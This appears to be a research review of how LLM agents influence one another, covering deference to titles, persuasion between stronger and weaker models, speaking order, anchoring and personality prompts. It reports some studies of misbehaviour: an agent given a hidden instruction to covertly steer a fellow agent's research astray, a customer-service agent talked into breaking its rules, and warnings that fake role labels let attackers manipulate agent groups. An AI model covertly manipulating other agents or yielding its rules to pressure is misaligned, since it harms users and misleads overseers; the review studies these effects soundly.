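If rank itself drove deference, agents should defer to a chief financial officer at least as much as to a peer. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested this in a simulated audit, using twelve model settings from four model families. An agent playing a senior associate at an accounting firm estimated a figure in a client's accounts, such as the reserve for customers who won't pay. Someone then told it that the estimate was too high or too low, without offering new evidence.

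The agents changed their estimates in response to the partner in charge of the audit, but also in response to a fellow associate and a reviewer from another firm. In most settings they did not do so for the client's chief financial officer. When the partner or the officer added a career inducement, the agents revised their estimates less and described the inducement as a threat to their independence.

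The most informative case is the outside reviewer, who changed the agents' estimates despite having no authority over them. Wang had expected agents to accept direction from inside their own firm and resist outsiders. Credibility explains the result better than rank does, since the financial officer has a high position but an obvious interest in the answer. The setting may exaggerate the contrast, because auditing has explicit rules about independence from clients and the models were probably trained on them. Following credible colleagues also did not guarantee good judgment, because under the auditing standards Wang cites, an estimate should change when new evidence arrives, and the colleagues had none.

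*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) also found little sign that rank matters. In 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy that 16 of them privately opposed. The backing for the policy ranged from a weak signal from peers to an order from the top. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, stronger backing did not significantly increase how often the opponents stayed neutral or spoke in favor. This is only weak evidence, because scenarios with different levels of backing also concerned different policies. Opponents were also told in their prompts that they wanted to fit in, and six of the eight models conformed more than 80% of the time, which left little room for authority to increase conformity.

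### Deference or obedience

Barkett's prompts assigned titles and also stated whose judgment took precedence. That statement was in the system prompt, where a developer sets out how the model should behave. An agent that gave way may therefore only have been following an instruction, as developers train models to do. On this objection, the 35-point gap shows that the agents did what the experimenter told them, and is not evidence of whether they pick up status from a conversation.

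Barkett largely accepts this because of a pilot study that gave the agents credentials without stating whose judgment took precedence. The gap was 6 points (p = 0.23), which doesn't rule out an effect of credentials. If the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the standard error was about 5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 16 points. Even 16 points would be less than half the gap that appeared once the prompt stated whose judgment took precedence.

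There is also a third possibility, which is that an agent treats a title as evidence of skill, without obeying anyone or responding to rank for its own sake. An experiment could separate the three explanations by using identical models, keeping the ratings fixed and changing only what an agent reads about its partner. The table shows when each explanation, taken alone, predicts that the agent will defer more than usual:

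| What the agent reads | Obedience | Evidence of skill | Rank itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your partner's judgment takes precedence", with no title | yes | no | no |
| A relevant title, with no instruction | no | yes | yes |
| An irrelevant title, such as army captain, with no instruction | no | no | yes |
| A relevant title, plus a record showing that the partner is no more accurate | no | no | yes |

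The existing studies cover parts of this table. Bajaj and Tiganj gave no instruction to defer and still found a large effect of the word "experts", so obedience can't be the whole explanation. Cho and colleagues found that relevant expertise counted for more than being an employer, which suggests that agents respond more to evidence of skill than to rank. The "team leader" tag that Qu and colleagues used raised errors by 5 points without any instruction, but this result is harder to interpret because a model may treat the tag as a sign of skill. The last row is the most useful for designers, since it would show whether agents stop relying on a title once they have better evidence.

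### False claims of authority

These explanations also make different predictions about impostors. If agents only obey their developer, an agent that calls itself the team leader in its own messages will gain no influence, but if they take titles as evidence of skill, the claim will work until something contradicts it. In all these studies, the experimenters invented the titles and the agents could not check them. Qu and colleagues warn that role labels could therefore give attackers an easy way to manipulate a group.

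Experiments on claims of authority made to a single model have had conflicting results. Wang cites one study in which an endorsement attributed to a verified source reversed most of a model's correct answers, and another in which presenting the user as an expert made almost no difference. The wording of the claim, the model and the task could all contribute to the conflict.

A user may not need a false title to sway an agent. In a study by Nakash and colleagues, a self-interested user persuaded a customer-service agent to grant an exception that its rules prohibited. Balakavi tested an agent that assessed sales leads. When a representative with a stake in the outcome contradicted the records, the agent followed the representative nearly every time.

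## The view that stronger models persuade weaker ones

A stronger model may have two advantages in a disagreement. It has more knowledge, so it can offer better evidence and answer objections. It should also be harder to mislead, because it can find the mistake in a partner's argument. If both advantages are real, two agents who disagree will usually settle on the stronger one's answer, whatever their titles, and a group will tend to follow its most competent member without anyone arranging it.

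There is better evidence that stronger models resist persuasion than that they persuade. "Stronger" here means more accurate on the task in question, but researchers seldom rank models that way. They mostly rank them by scores on some other test or by size, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In model names, "8B" means eight billion parameters.

### Larger models as speakers

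Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had one model try to persuade another to support a claim on a disputed topic. The listener rated its support for the claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the speaker's gain was the rise in that rating. They ran 475 cases, with either one or three rounds of persuasion. The listener was always Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

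| Speaker | Gain after one round | Gain after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

After three rounds, DeepSeek-R1, a model with 685 billion parameters, had gained at least three times as much as any of the small models. Larger models also repeated themselves less from one round to the next, which may have helped. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and gained hardly any more.

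The advantage also depends on who is listening. Cheng and You tried DeepSeek-R1 on two other listeners. Separately, they took a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and trained it by rewarding it for persuading Llama 3.1 8B. These are the gains after three rounds (for one of the two training methods they used, which gave similar results):

| Listener | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B, trained | DeepSeek-R1 |
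|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

With Llama 3.1 8B as the listener, DeepSeek-R1 gained six times as much as the untrained 3B model, but with the other two listeners it gained only about a third more. With a single message to Mistral 7B, the trained 3B model gained 1.45 and DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.48, although DeepSeek-R1 has more than 200 times as many parameters. Much of the spread in the first table therefore comes from the choice of a listener that few speakers could persuade.

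For single messages, changing the listener made more difference than changing the speaker. DeepSeek-R1's gain ranged from 0.23 to 1.48 across the three listeners, while the gains of the seven speakers facing Llama 3.1 8B ranged only from 0.01 to 0.23.

### What reasoning adds

Some models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects persuasion. They had seven models, three of which could run with or without reasoning, try to persuade one another in pairs. On factual multiple-choice questions, they kept only the cases where the listener had first answered correctly, then told the speaker to treat a particular wrong option as true and argue for it. On matters of opinion, the speaker tried to move the listener one step on a scale of support, neutrality and opposition.

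Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on a mathematics test. Weaker listeners were persuaded more often, as the capability view predicts, but weaker speakers were about as persuasive as stronger ones.

Reasoning helped listeners keep their correct answers. It lowered the rate at which they adopted the wrong option by an average of 3.4 percentage points when they couldn't see the speakers' working, and by 10.4 points when they could. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step had a smaller effect.

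Speakers benefited from showing their reasoning, which raised the persuasion rate on factual questions by 21 points on average. When the speaker reasoned but did not show it, the average effect ranged from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 1.7, depending on the model.

To test whether listeners found the reasoning convincing, Zhao and colleagues replaced the working with either filler or the conclusion repeated, keeping the text the same length as the original. They used one pair of small models, with Hunyuan 7B as speaker and Qwen2.5 7B as listener.

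| What went with the speaker's message | Listener adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The speaker's own working | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler symbols | 62.3% |
| Random pieces of text | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's working on the same question | 32.4% |

Filler alone produced 16.0 of the 19.5 points that the real working added. Persuasion also rose with the amount of filler, from 47.0% with 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to 67.8% with 1,000. Content still mattered somewhat, since working borrowed from Gemini 2.5 Flash made the message less persuasive than no working at all. The borrowed working may have contradicted the speaker's message or admitted that the assigned answer was wrong.

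If listeners respond to length and repetition, a weak agent can gain influence just by writing more, which would count against the view that stronger models persuade weaker ones. But both models in this test were small, and stronger listeners may pay more attention to content.

### Persuasion along a chain

Agents often pass conclusions along a chain. For example, one agent summarizes a source, a second drafts from the summary, and a third approves the draft. If agent A persuades B in 60% of trials, and B then persuades C in 50% of those, A's answer reaches C in 30% of trials. A chain can therefore work better than direct persuasion only if the agents in the middle are easy to persuade and are better than A at persuading C.

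Zhao and colleagues found that persuading a model through an intermediary can work worse or better than persuading it directly. On factual questions, Qwen3 32B persuaded Hunyuan 7B in 54.2% of trials directly, but in only 19.6% through Llama 3 8B. On matters of opinion, one chain did slightly better than the direct route, at 65.5% compared with 63.9%.

They also varied the length of the chain. Llama 3 8B always started it, DeepSeek-R1 was always the final target, and the agents in between ran on 7B models:

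| Steps in the chain | Opinion | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct) | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| 3, with the middle agents in another order | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 21.2% | 5.7% |

On matters of opinion, the small model persuaded DeepSeek-R1 almost three times as often through two other small models as it did directly. Testing only the direct pair would have made the stronger model look fairly safe from the weaker one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent in the middle may restate the argument in a style that suits the final listener. The middle agents may also have been better than Llama 3 8B at persuading DeepSeek-R1. Reordering the middle agents changed the rate by nearly ten points, so these figures don't support any general rule about the best chain length.

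### Measuring influence when both agents have a view

The peer-influence study by Laustsen and colleagues lets two models disagree instead of assigning one to persuade the other. Each model defends a label it chose itself. In the first round, both models label each text alone. In the second, the listener sees its own label and explanation next to the speaker's opposing label and explanation, then chooses again. The models then swap roles on the same texts. The study measures influence as the shift in the listener's label probabilities between the two rounds, over ten runs of each.

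Suppose a listener working alone labels a text "sarcastic" in seven runs of ten and "literal" in three, and the speaker has also produced both labels. The researchers can then test influence in both directions:

| Speaker argues for | Listener's probability of that label, alone | After reading the speaker | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Sarcastic | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 |

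The influence score for this text is the sum of the two shifts, 0.7. The highest possible score is 1, because the first probability can rise by at most 0.7 and the second by at most 0.3. If the speaker had always said "literal", there would be only one shift, with a maximum of 0.7. The researchers rescale such cases so that the maximum is again 1, which would turn a shift of 0.5 into about 0.71.

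They record negative shifts separately, as backfiring. If the listener chose "literal" in only one run of ten after reading an argument for it, the shift would be −0.2.

Finally, they average the scores over texts and over the possible kinds of disagreement, such as when a listener that always gives one label faces a speaker whose label varies. Each kind counts equally, however rare it is. This makes pairs of models easier to compare, but the score doesn't show how often a listener would give way in ordinary use.

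### Susceptibility mattered more than persuasiveness

Laustsen and colleagues applied this to 238,682 texts and seven open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters for anyone to run. The models judged whether statements were positive or negative, answered yes-or-no questions that called for common sense, and decided whether remarks were sarcastic. The table shows the average influence that three other models had on each listener, using the largest model tested from each family:

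| Listener | Sarcasm | Common sense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Llama 70B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

Across models and tasks, susceptibility varied more (standard deviation 0.19) than persuasiveness (0.10), so which model is listening predicts the outcome better than which model is speaking. A model can also be both persuasive and easy to persuade. Gemma 27B strongly shifted every other model and was also the easiest to shift.

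GPT-OSS 20B, the smallest of the four, was the only one that combined strong persuasion with stability. On sarcasm, its influence on Llama 70B was 0.58, and Llama's influence on it was 0.11. Qwen 72B and Llama 70B are about the same size, yet Qwen's influence on Llama was 0.53 and Llama's on Qwen was 0.13.

To isolate the effect of size, Laustsen and colleagues paired large and small models from the same family. Larger models were more persuasive on average, but mostly because they had more influence on copies of themselves. In mixed pairs of Gemma or Llama models, the smaller model had about as much influence as the larger one, or more. On sarcasm, for instance, Llama 8B's influence on Llama 70B was 0.47, while 70B's influence on 8B was 0.41 (averages calculated from the researchers' detailed scores). Qwen was the exception, at 0.16 for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger.

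Listeners were not consistently easier or harder to persuade when paired with a different model instead of a copy of themselves. On sarcasm, GPT-OSS 20B gave way far more to its copy (0.67) than to other models (0.14), whereas Llama 70B gave way slightly less to its copy. These comparisons are imperfect because two copies can disagree only on texts where the model gives inconsistent answers.

Laustsen and colleagues found that models that gave more consistent answers tended to be easier to sway. They measured a model's certainty as the share of texts it labeled the same way in all ten runs, and this share had a rank correlation of 0.61 with susceptibility (p = 0.036). Gemma 27B was consistent on at least 97% of texts in every task, while GPT-OSS 20B gave mixed labels on 16% to 58% of texts, depending on the task.

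The correlation rests on only twelve points (four models on three tasks), and it drops to about 0.4 without Gemma. A model can also be certain in this sense and still be wrong. On sarcasm, Gemma never changed its answers, but it gave more than 90% of texts the same label when the true labels split roughly evenly. It would be reasonable for such a model to defer to its partner. The safer conclusion is that consistency alone doesn't protect an agent from persuasion.

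### Listeners that hardened

Some listeners moved away from the speaker's answer. This backfiring occurred in about 15% of cases on sarcasm, 12% on common sense and 7% on sentiment. For some pairs of models, the rate was above 40%. The effect was strongest in Qwen 72B. Smaller speakers caused more backfiring, perhaps because they gave poorer explanations.

A listener may also become more fixed in its answer for a reason that has little to do with the speaker. For example, a model might label a text "literal" in three runs of ten, but if it then reads its own earlier answer, "sarcastic", it may repeat that answer every time. The probability of "literal" would fall from 0.3 to 0 even if the model ignored the speaker entirely.

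An extra test suggests that this happened with Qwen 72B. When the researchers removed Qwen's earlier answer from the prompt, Llama 70B's influence on it rose from 0.13 to 0.76, and the backfiring score went from −0.58 to −0.03. Llama 70B's scores as a listener barely changed when its earlier answer was removed, so this doesn't explain every case. Showing listeners only their own earlier answer, with no speaker, would separate the two causes.

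Explanations mattered as well. In another test, the researchers swapped the answers of GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 70B, so that each model read its own answer as its partner's and vice versa. Both still leaned toward the answer GPT-OSS had written. GPT-OSS's explanations averaged 23 words and Llama's averaged 7, and many of Llama's gave no real argument. GPT-OSS's explanations may have been more persuasive because they were better, but given the experiments with filler, their length could also be the reason.

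The models in this study were compressed by rounding each parameter to four bits, which can change a model's behavior unpredictably. They also made binary choices after a single exchange, and none was a large commercial model. The results are good evidence against a general rule that larger models win, but they don't show how today's strongest systems would fare against weaker ones.

### Newer models in longer exchanges

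*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one setting, two research agents shared a forum and files while working on a machine-learning problem. One had a hidden instruction to steer the other toward an unproductive line of research. A grading model judged how far the second agent's research had drifted that way.

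The hidden instruction raised the rate of substantial drift by 21 points on average, but the effect varied widely between pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the rate by more than 62 points when its target ran on the same model. The effect was significant in 12 of the 23 pairs, and the researchers detected none in the other 11. They aimed for 51 runs without the instruction and 102 with it for each pair, so they could easily have missed an effect of ten points.

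Persuasiveness varied a great deal by speaker here, but it did not follow the order of capability. Grok 4.1 Fast had large effects on at least two of its three targets, more than the newer Grok 4.20 did. GPT-5.4 was in the weakest group, along with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Willingness may be part of the reason, since even a capable model will have little effect if it is reluctant to manipulate a colleague.

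In another setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. When Smith and colleagues told an agent to be persuasive, it got its preferred slot in 36.3% of runs, up from 2.7%. But 34.9% of runs ended with no meeting, most often because Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered a compromise and the persuader refused it. Trying to persuade left the persuader worse off in five of the six pairs where Sonnet 4.6 was the listener, but better off in seven of the twelve pairs with the other two listeners. In three further settings, where one agent needed another's approval, there was no clear ranking of persuaders.

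### Why the studies disagree

In several of these studies, only one side argues. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), a master's thesis from Eindhoven, also uses this design, with a "convincer" arguing to a "skeptic" and each playing an invented person. Roy measures persuasion by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the skeptic's beliefs before and after the argument, which shows how much the beliefs changed but not in which direction. A skeptic whose belief in a claim goes from 50% to 80% gets the same score as one whose belief goes from 50% to 20%, so on its own the measure can't distinguish persuasion from hardening against the claim.

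One-sided designs also leave out the main reason to expect a stronger agent to win a real disagreement, which is that it is right more often. Suppose the stronger of two agents is right in 70% of their disagreements and the weaker one in the other 30%, and both give way to a correct argument 80% of the time and to an incorrect one 40% of the time. The stronger agent then changes the weaker one's answer in 68% of disagreements (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4), and the weaker changes the stronger's in 52% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4), even though they argue equally well and are equally easy to persuade.

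Zhao and colleagues' factual questions could not test whether stronger models persuade more by being right more often, because the speaker always argued for a wrong answer to a listener that had started with the right one. Knowing the subject is of little use in that position, so their finding that strong speakers did no better than weak ones is mainly about skill at defending false answers. Laustsen and colleagues let models defend their own answers, but they gave equal weight to every kind of disagreement, which could hide part of an advantage that comes from being right more often. Xu and colleagues came closer to a direct test by measuring influence shares in sequential debates, although the order of speaking also affects who prevails there.

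Zhao and colleagues found models easier to persuade on matters of opinion than on factual questions, where a listener can rely on what it knows. Cheng and You used only disputed claims, so the large gains they found for stronger speakers may not apply to questions with checkable answers. Task difficulty seems to have a less regular effect. Laustsen and colleagues write that harder tasks produced larger shifts, but in the table of listeners above, the average is lowest for sarcasm, the hardest task, at 0.49, compared with 0.58 for common sense and 0.67 for sentiment.

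Using a single listener, as in Cheng and You's main comparison, makes the speaker's ability look more important than it is, because every difference in the results has to come from the speakers. Laustsen and colleagues varied both speakers and listeners and found that listeners differed more than speakers did.

The studies use different measures of a model's strength. Cheng and You compared models by size, as did Laustsen and colleagues, while Zhao and colleagues used mathematics scores and Barkett used general specifications. GPT-OSS 20B may well reason better than the larger Llama 70B, in which case its influence on Llama fits the view that more capable models persuade less capable ones. Laustsen and colleagues checked accuracy after the exchange. Small models benefited more from large partners than large models did from small ones, which suggests that larger models often contributed something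 useful. Discussion improved accuracy most on sarcasm and generally reduced it on sentiment.

### Judging between rival arguments

An agent that hears two colleagues argue for opposite answers has a harder decision to make than one that hears a single argument. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) study this using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges had disagreed in each case, so neither answer was clearly correct. Advocate models of varying quality wrote arguments for each side, and other models decided the cases. Suttle and Lillis measure how much a decision depends on which advocate argued for which side.

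They point out that a good judge must be open to persuasion, but shouldn't just side with the most skillful advocate. A model that hears one speaker can look robust by ignoring everything it hears, but when there are two speakers, it has to recognize the better argument to respond to it. A weak model that can't tell the arguments apart might choose almost at random, so the quality of the advocates would have no effect on its decisions. It would then look harder to persuade than a strong model that noticed the difference.

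Suttle and Lillis ran both one-sided and two-sided trials and found that the setting changed how persuadable models appeared. A model's resistance to a single colleague is therefore a poor guide to how it would act as the deciding agent in a group. A designer choosing a model for that role would need to test it with arguments on both sides, including cases where the weaker advocate has the right answer.

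## The view that agents follow whoever speaks first or most firmly

The third view holds that an agent's influence depends on when it speaks and how firmly it keeps to its answer, whereas the first two attribute influence to who the agent is. The same model with the same answer would win more often if it spoke before the other agents or refused to change its answer, and a weak model could prevail over a strong one by doing either. Every sequential debate needs a speaking order, so its designers would give some agents more influence than others, even if they didn't intend to.

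There is good evidence that agents in a sequential debate gain influence by speaking first or by refusing to give way, but much weaker evidence that a confident tone helps.

### How the first answer shapes later ones

In a sequential debate, only the first agent answers independently, so a later agent may never mention the different answer it would have given on its own.

In one debate run by Xu and colleagues, three agents discussed what engineers base the dimensions of a key on, a key being the piece of metal that locks a gear to a shaft. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate it spoke third, after two copies of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had both chosen the thickness of the key. It agreed with them at once, so the right answer never entered the discussion, and all three kept the wrong one to the end.

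An agent can adopt a peer's answer before it has written any reasoning. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examines responses in which an agent changed its answer after reading a peer's message. The researchers cut off the agent's written reasoning at several points, including before the first word, and made the model answer immediately. Sometimes the model gave the new answer with no reasoning written, in which case the reasoning in the original response did not produce it.

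### The stronger agent speaking first or last

Xu and colleagues ran each debate in two orders, with the stronger agent speaking either before or after two copies of the weaker one. They used ten pairings of seven models and 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. They also ranked the models by how accurately each answered the same questions alone, which few of the persuasion studies did.

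| Benchmark | Stronger agent's influence share, speaking first | Speaking last | Group accuracy, stronger agent first | Stronger agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 82.2% | 63.1% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 74.8% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems) | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
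| All four | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The stronger agent's influence share fell by 21 points when it was moved from first to last. The drop was largest on SuperGPQA, where the weaker side won most disagreements if it spoke first. It was smallest on algebra, perhaps because an agent can check another agent's algebra by working through it.

Capability still mattered. The table below compares the pairing with the largest gap in solo accuracy and the one with the smallest, averaged over the four benchmarks:

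| Stronger agent | Two weaker agents | Gap in solo accuracy (points) | Influence share, stronger first | Stronger last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 92% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 73% | 36% |

Across all the pairings, Xu and colleagues estimate that speaking first raises an agent's influence share by 21 points at the average gap (also about 21 points). The advantage shrinks by about 0.39 points for each extra point of gap, so it would be about 25 points at a gap of 11 and 17 at a gap of 31. A much stronger agent therefore loses less influence by speaking last than a slightly stronger one. The effect of speaking order on accuracy did not clearly change with the gap.

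### Why accuracy changed so little

A shift of 21 points in influence share changed accuracy by only 2.3 points. The change in accuracy has to be much smaller than the shift in influence. The models' average solo accuracies, 62.3% and 41.3%, differ only because of questions on which they give different answers. If a group switched from always following the weaker agent on those questions to always following the stronger one, its accuracy would rise by roughly the whole difference, 21 points. A 21-point shift in influence share is about a fifth of that switch, so it should change accuracy by about 4.4 points.

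The actual gain was about half as large. Speaking order probably mattered most on questions where the stronger agent was unsure, and that agent's advantage would be smaller on those questions. In either order, the groups did better than the stronger model working alone, so putting the stronger agent last reduced the benefit of the debate without eliminating it.

The stronger agent was also outnumbered two to one, so it is hard to tell how much of the 21 points comes from speaking order. If the weaker agents speak first and both give the same answer they would give alone, they already have a majority, and the stronger agent can't change that round's vote. If the stronger agent speaks first, it only has to persuade one of them. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that majority pressure makes agents less likely to correct errors independently, which could account for part of the loss.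 Debates among three equally accurate models that start from three different answers would show the effect of order without an initial majority.

The stronger agent's results are also more impressive because it was outnumbered. In a vote without discussion, the two copies of the weaker model would have won every disagreement. Yet the stronger agent's answer won 59% of the disagreements even when it spoke last, so at least one weaker agent must often have adopted it.

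Some features of the experiment may exaggerate the copying. With multiple-choice questions, an agent can agree by repeating a letter and cannot take a middle position. Xu and colleagues also asked for very brief explanations, which gave late speakers little room to argue. The stronger agent in all ten pairings was one of two Google models, so the results may not hold for other model families.

### Speaking order and order on the page

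Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, seem to have found that later answers have more influence than earlier ones. In their main experiment, ten copies of one model first answer independently, then each reads the others' answers in a set order and answers again. Using the answer key to move the correct answers to the end of the list raised the accuracy of a group of Qwen2.5 3B agents on a logic task from 41.2% to 64.0%. GPT-4o-mini gained less, improving from 87.2% to 90.4% on the same task and staying at 76.4% on a set of mathematics problems.

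In a second experiment on a few selected questions, Zhang and colleagues showed the model 40 correct answers followed by a growing number of wrong ones, and then did the reverse. The model tended to favor whichever answers came later. Twenty later answers were enough to change accuracy by 50%, even after 40 opposing ones.

The two studies vary different things. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, every agent writes its first answer before reading anyone else's, so the order of the answers affects only how an agent weighs them. In a sequential debate, the order also affects the answers themselves, because later speakers may adopt the first speaker's answer. If they have done so by the time an agent reads the whole record, it hardly matters which message comes last.

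A preference for later text should, if anything, have helped the last speaker in Xu and colleagues' debates, whose message is the most recent one when the next round begins. Either the advantage of speaking first outweighed that preference, or the models don't have much of it. Researchers could test which explanation is right by keeping the speaking order fixed and shuffling the messages before each agent reads them.

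Designers could remove the advantage of speaking first by collecting each agent's first answer independently. However, an agent that sums up the discussion may still favor the end of the transcript.

### Debates in which order mattered less

The first speaker's advantage doesn't always last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates among a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent on topics such as abortion and gun violence, run in all six possible speaking orders. In the opening statements and early rounds, all three agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the concluding remarks. Unlike agents answering a science question, these agents had assigned political identities to return to.

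*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares three settings in debates between agents of the same kind: speaking order, anonymity and temperature (the randomness in a model's choice of words). Speaking order had the largest effect on accuracy, but the effect was small on five of the datasets. Speaking order could still have a large effect on influence, because changing which agent prevails does little to the group's accuracy if the agents are about equally accurate.

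Agents may also change their answers too rarely for speaking order to matter much. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that in six debate settings, agents ended with the option they started with in 92% to 97% of cases. This may be partly because many of them agreed from the start. In one set of replies the researchers examined, 52% expressed strong agreement with the message they answered.

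### First offers in markets and negotiations

In a market, an agent can gain from going first without persuading anyone. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents look for restaurants and building contractors, and businesses' agents send them proposals. Customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. The preference was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

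Bansal and colleagues tested the order of search results separately, using three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3 4B chose the last business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. List order therefore had little effect on the stronger models, but they still favored the business that replied first.

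Bansal and colleagues describe a bias toward first proposals, in which agents settle for the first acceptable offer without comparing it with others. This differs from deference because an agent that stops looking hasn't moved its view toward anyone else's. It can be sensible if later offers are unlikely to be better. But it favors quick replies over good ones, and a designer could prevent it by making the agent wait until several proposals have arrived.

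In price negotiations, the first offer affects the final price through anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first number one hears. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) reports on 100 games in which one GPT-4 agent sold an item to another. The seller's opening price and the final price had a rank correlation of 0.72. The agents often split the difference between their positions. If the buyer offers 40 and they split the difference, a seller who opens at 60 gets 50, and one who opens at 80 gets 60.

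The later paper *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested whether the opening price affects the final price, which a correlation alone can't show. Sellers opened at either $550 or $520 for a camera. The higher opening generally led to a higher final price, and prices were lower still when the buyer made the first offer.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes anchoring in a market with several agents on each side. A seller who follows another seller has to beat the price already on offer, so the first offer naturally affects other sellers. Buyers' first bids also clustered around the first offer, even though those bids had no such constraint.

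Speaking first seems to make little difference to whether agents reach a deal. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached agreement 98.4% of the time when the buyer opened and 99.4% when the seller did. They captured 94.8% and 96.1% of the possible joint gains, respectively, before accounting for delay. These figures don't measure how the two sides divided the gains, which is where an opening offer would have its effect as an anchor.

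An opening price is a clue to what the other side will accept, so it is reasonable for an agent to move somewhat toward it. The first answer to a science question can be a clue to the correct answer only if the agent who gives it is likely to be right.

### Refusing to give way

To test the effect of manner, Xu and colleagues used personality prompts based on two traits from the Big Five, a standard model of human personality. Agreeableness concerns how readily someone accommodates others, and extraversion how assertively they express themselves. The stronger agent always spoke last in these debates. The table shows how each instruction changed its influence share and the group's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with debates without personality prompts:

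| Instruction | Given to | Stronger agent's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge others' reasoning and resist changing your answer (low agreeableness) | Stronger agent | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| | Weaker agents | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Accommodate others and favor compromise (high agreeableness) | Stronger agent | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| | Weaker agents | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Argue confidently and assertively (high extraversion) | Stronger agent | −3.0 | −2.2 |
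| | Weaker agents | +3.9 | +0.1 |
| Argue in a reserved, cautious way (low extraversion) | Stronger agent | −4.1 | −2.5 |
| | Weaker agents | +3.9 | +0.8 |

The less agreeable side consistently gained influence, but this improved accuracy only when that side was the stronger agent. Refusing to give way is useful because it keeps an answer in the discussion. When Xu and colleagues made the stronger agent less agreeable and repeated the debate about the machine key, that agent kept to the shaft diameter and explained what was wrong with the other answer. Both weaker agents switched to the correct answer in the second round.

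Giving the stronger agent more influence did not always improve accuracy. When Xu and colleagues made the stronger agent less agreeable and the weaker agents more agreeable, the stronger agent's influence share rose from 68.4%, the figure when only the stronger agent had a prompt, to 71.4%. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. The weaker agents are sometimes right when the stronger one is wrong, and they may drop those correct answers if they are too agreeable.

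The gain in accuracy is small, less than the gain from letting the stronger agent speak first, and may depend on the prompt's wording. Xu and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt, which named the trait without telling the agent what to do, on the pairing of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The best of the eight personality conditions, low agreeableness in the stronger agent, gave an accuracy of 74.2%. The same pairing had reached about 74.4% without any personality prompt (averaged from the researchers' detailed results), so the shorter prompt did not improve accuracy.

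Opposition can also have little effect. In an additional experiment in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, the researchers told one agent to oppose whatever its partner had said. It did so in every reply, but the partner rarely changed position. The probability that the partner would choose its original option fell by only 2.5 points for one model and 3.9 for another.

### Sounding confident

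The high-extraversion prompt is a fairly direct test of a confident tone, and its results barely differed from those of the opposite prompt. The stronger agent's influence share was only 1.1 points higher when it argued confidently than when it argued cautiously. For the weaker agents, the two prompts had practically the same effect.

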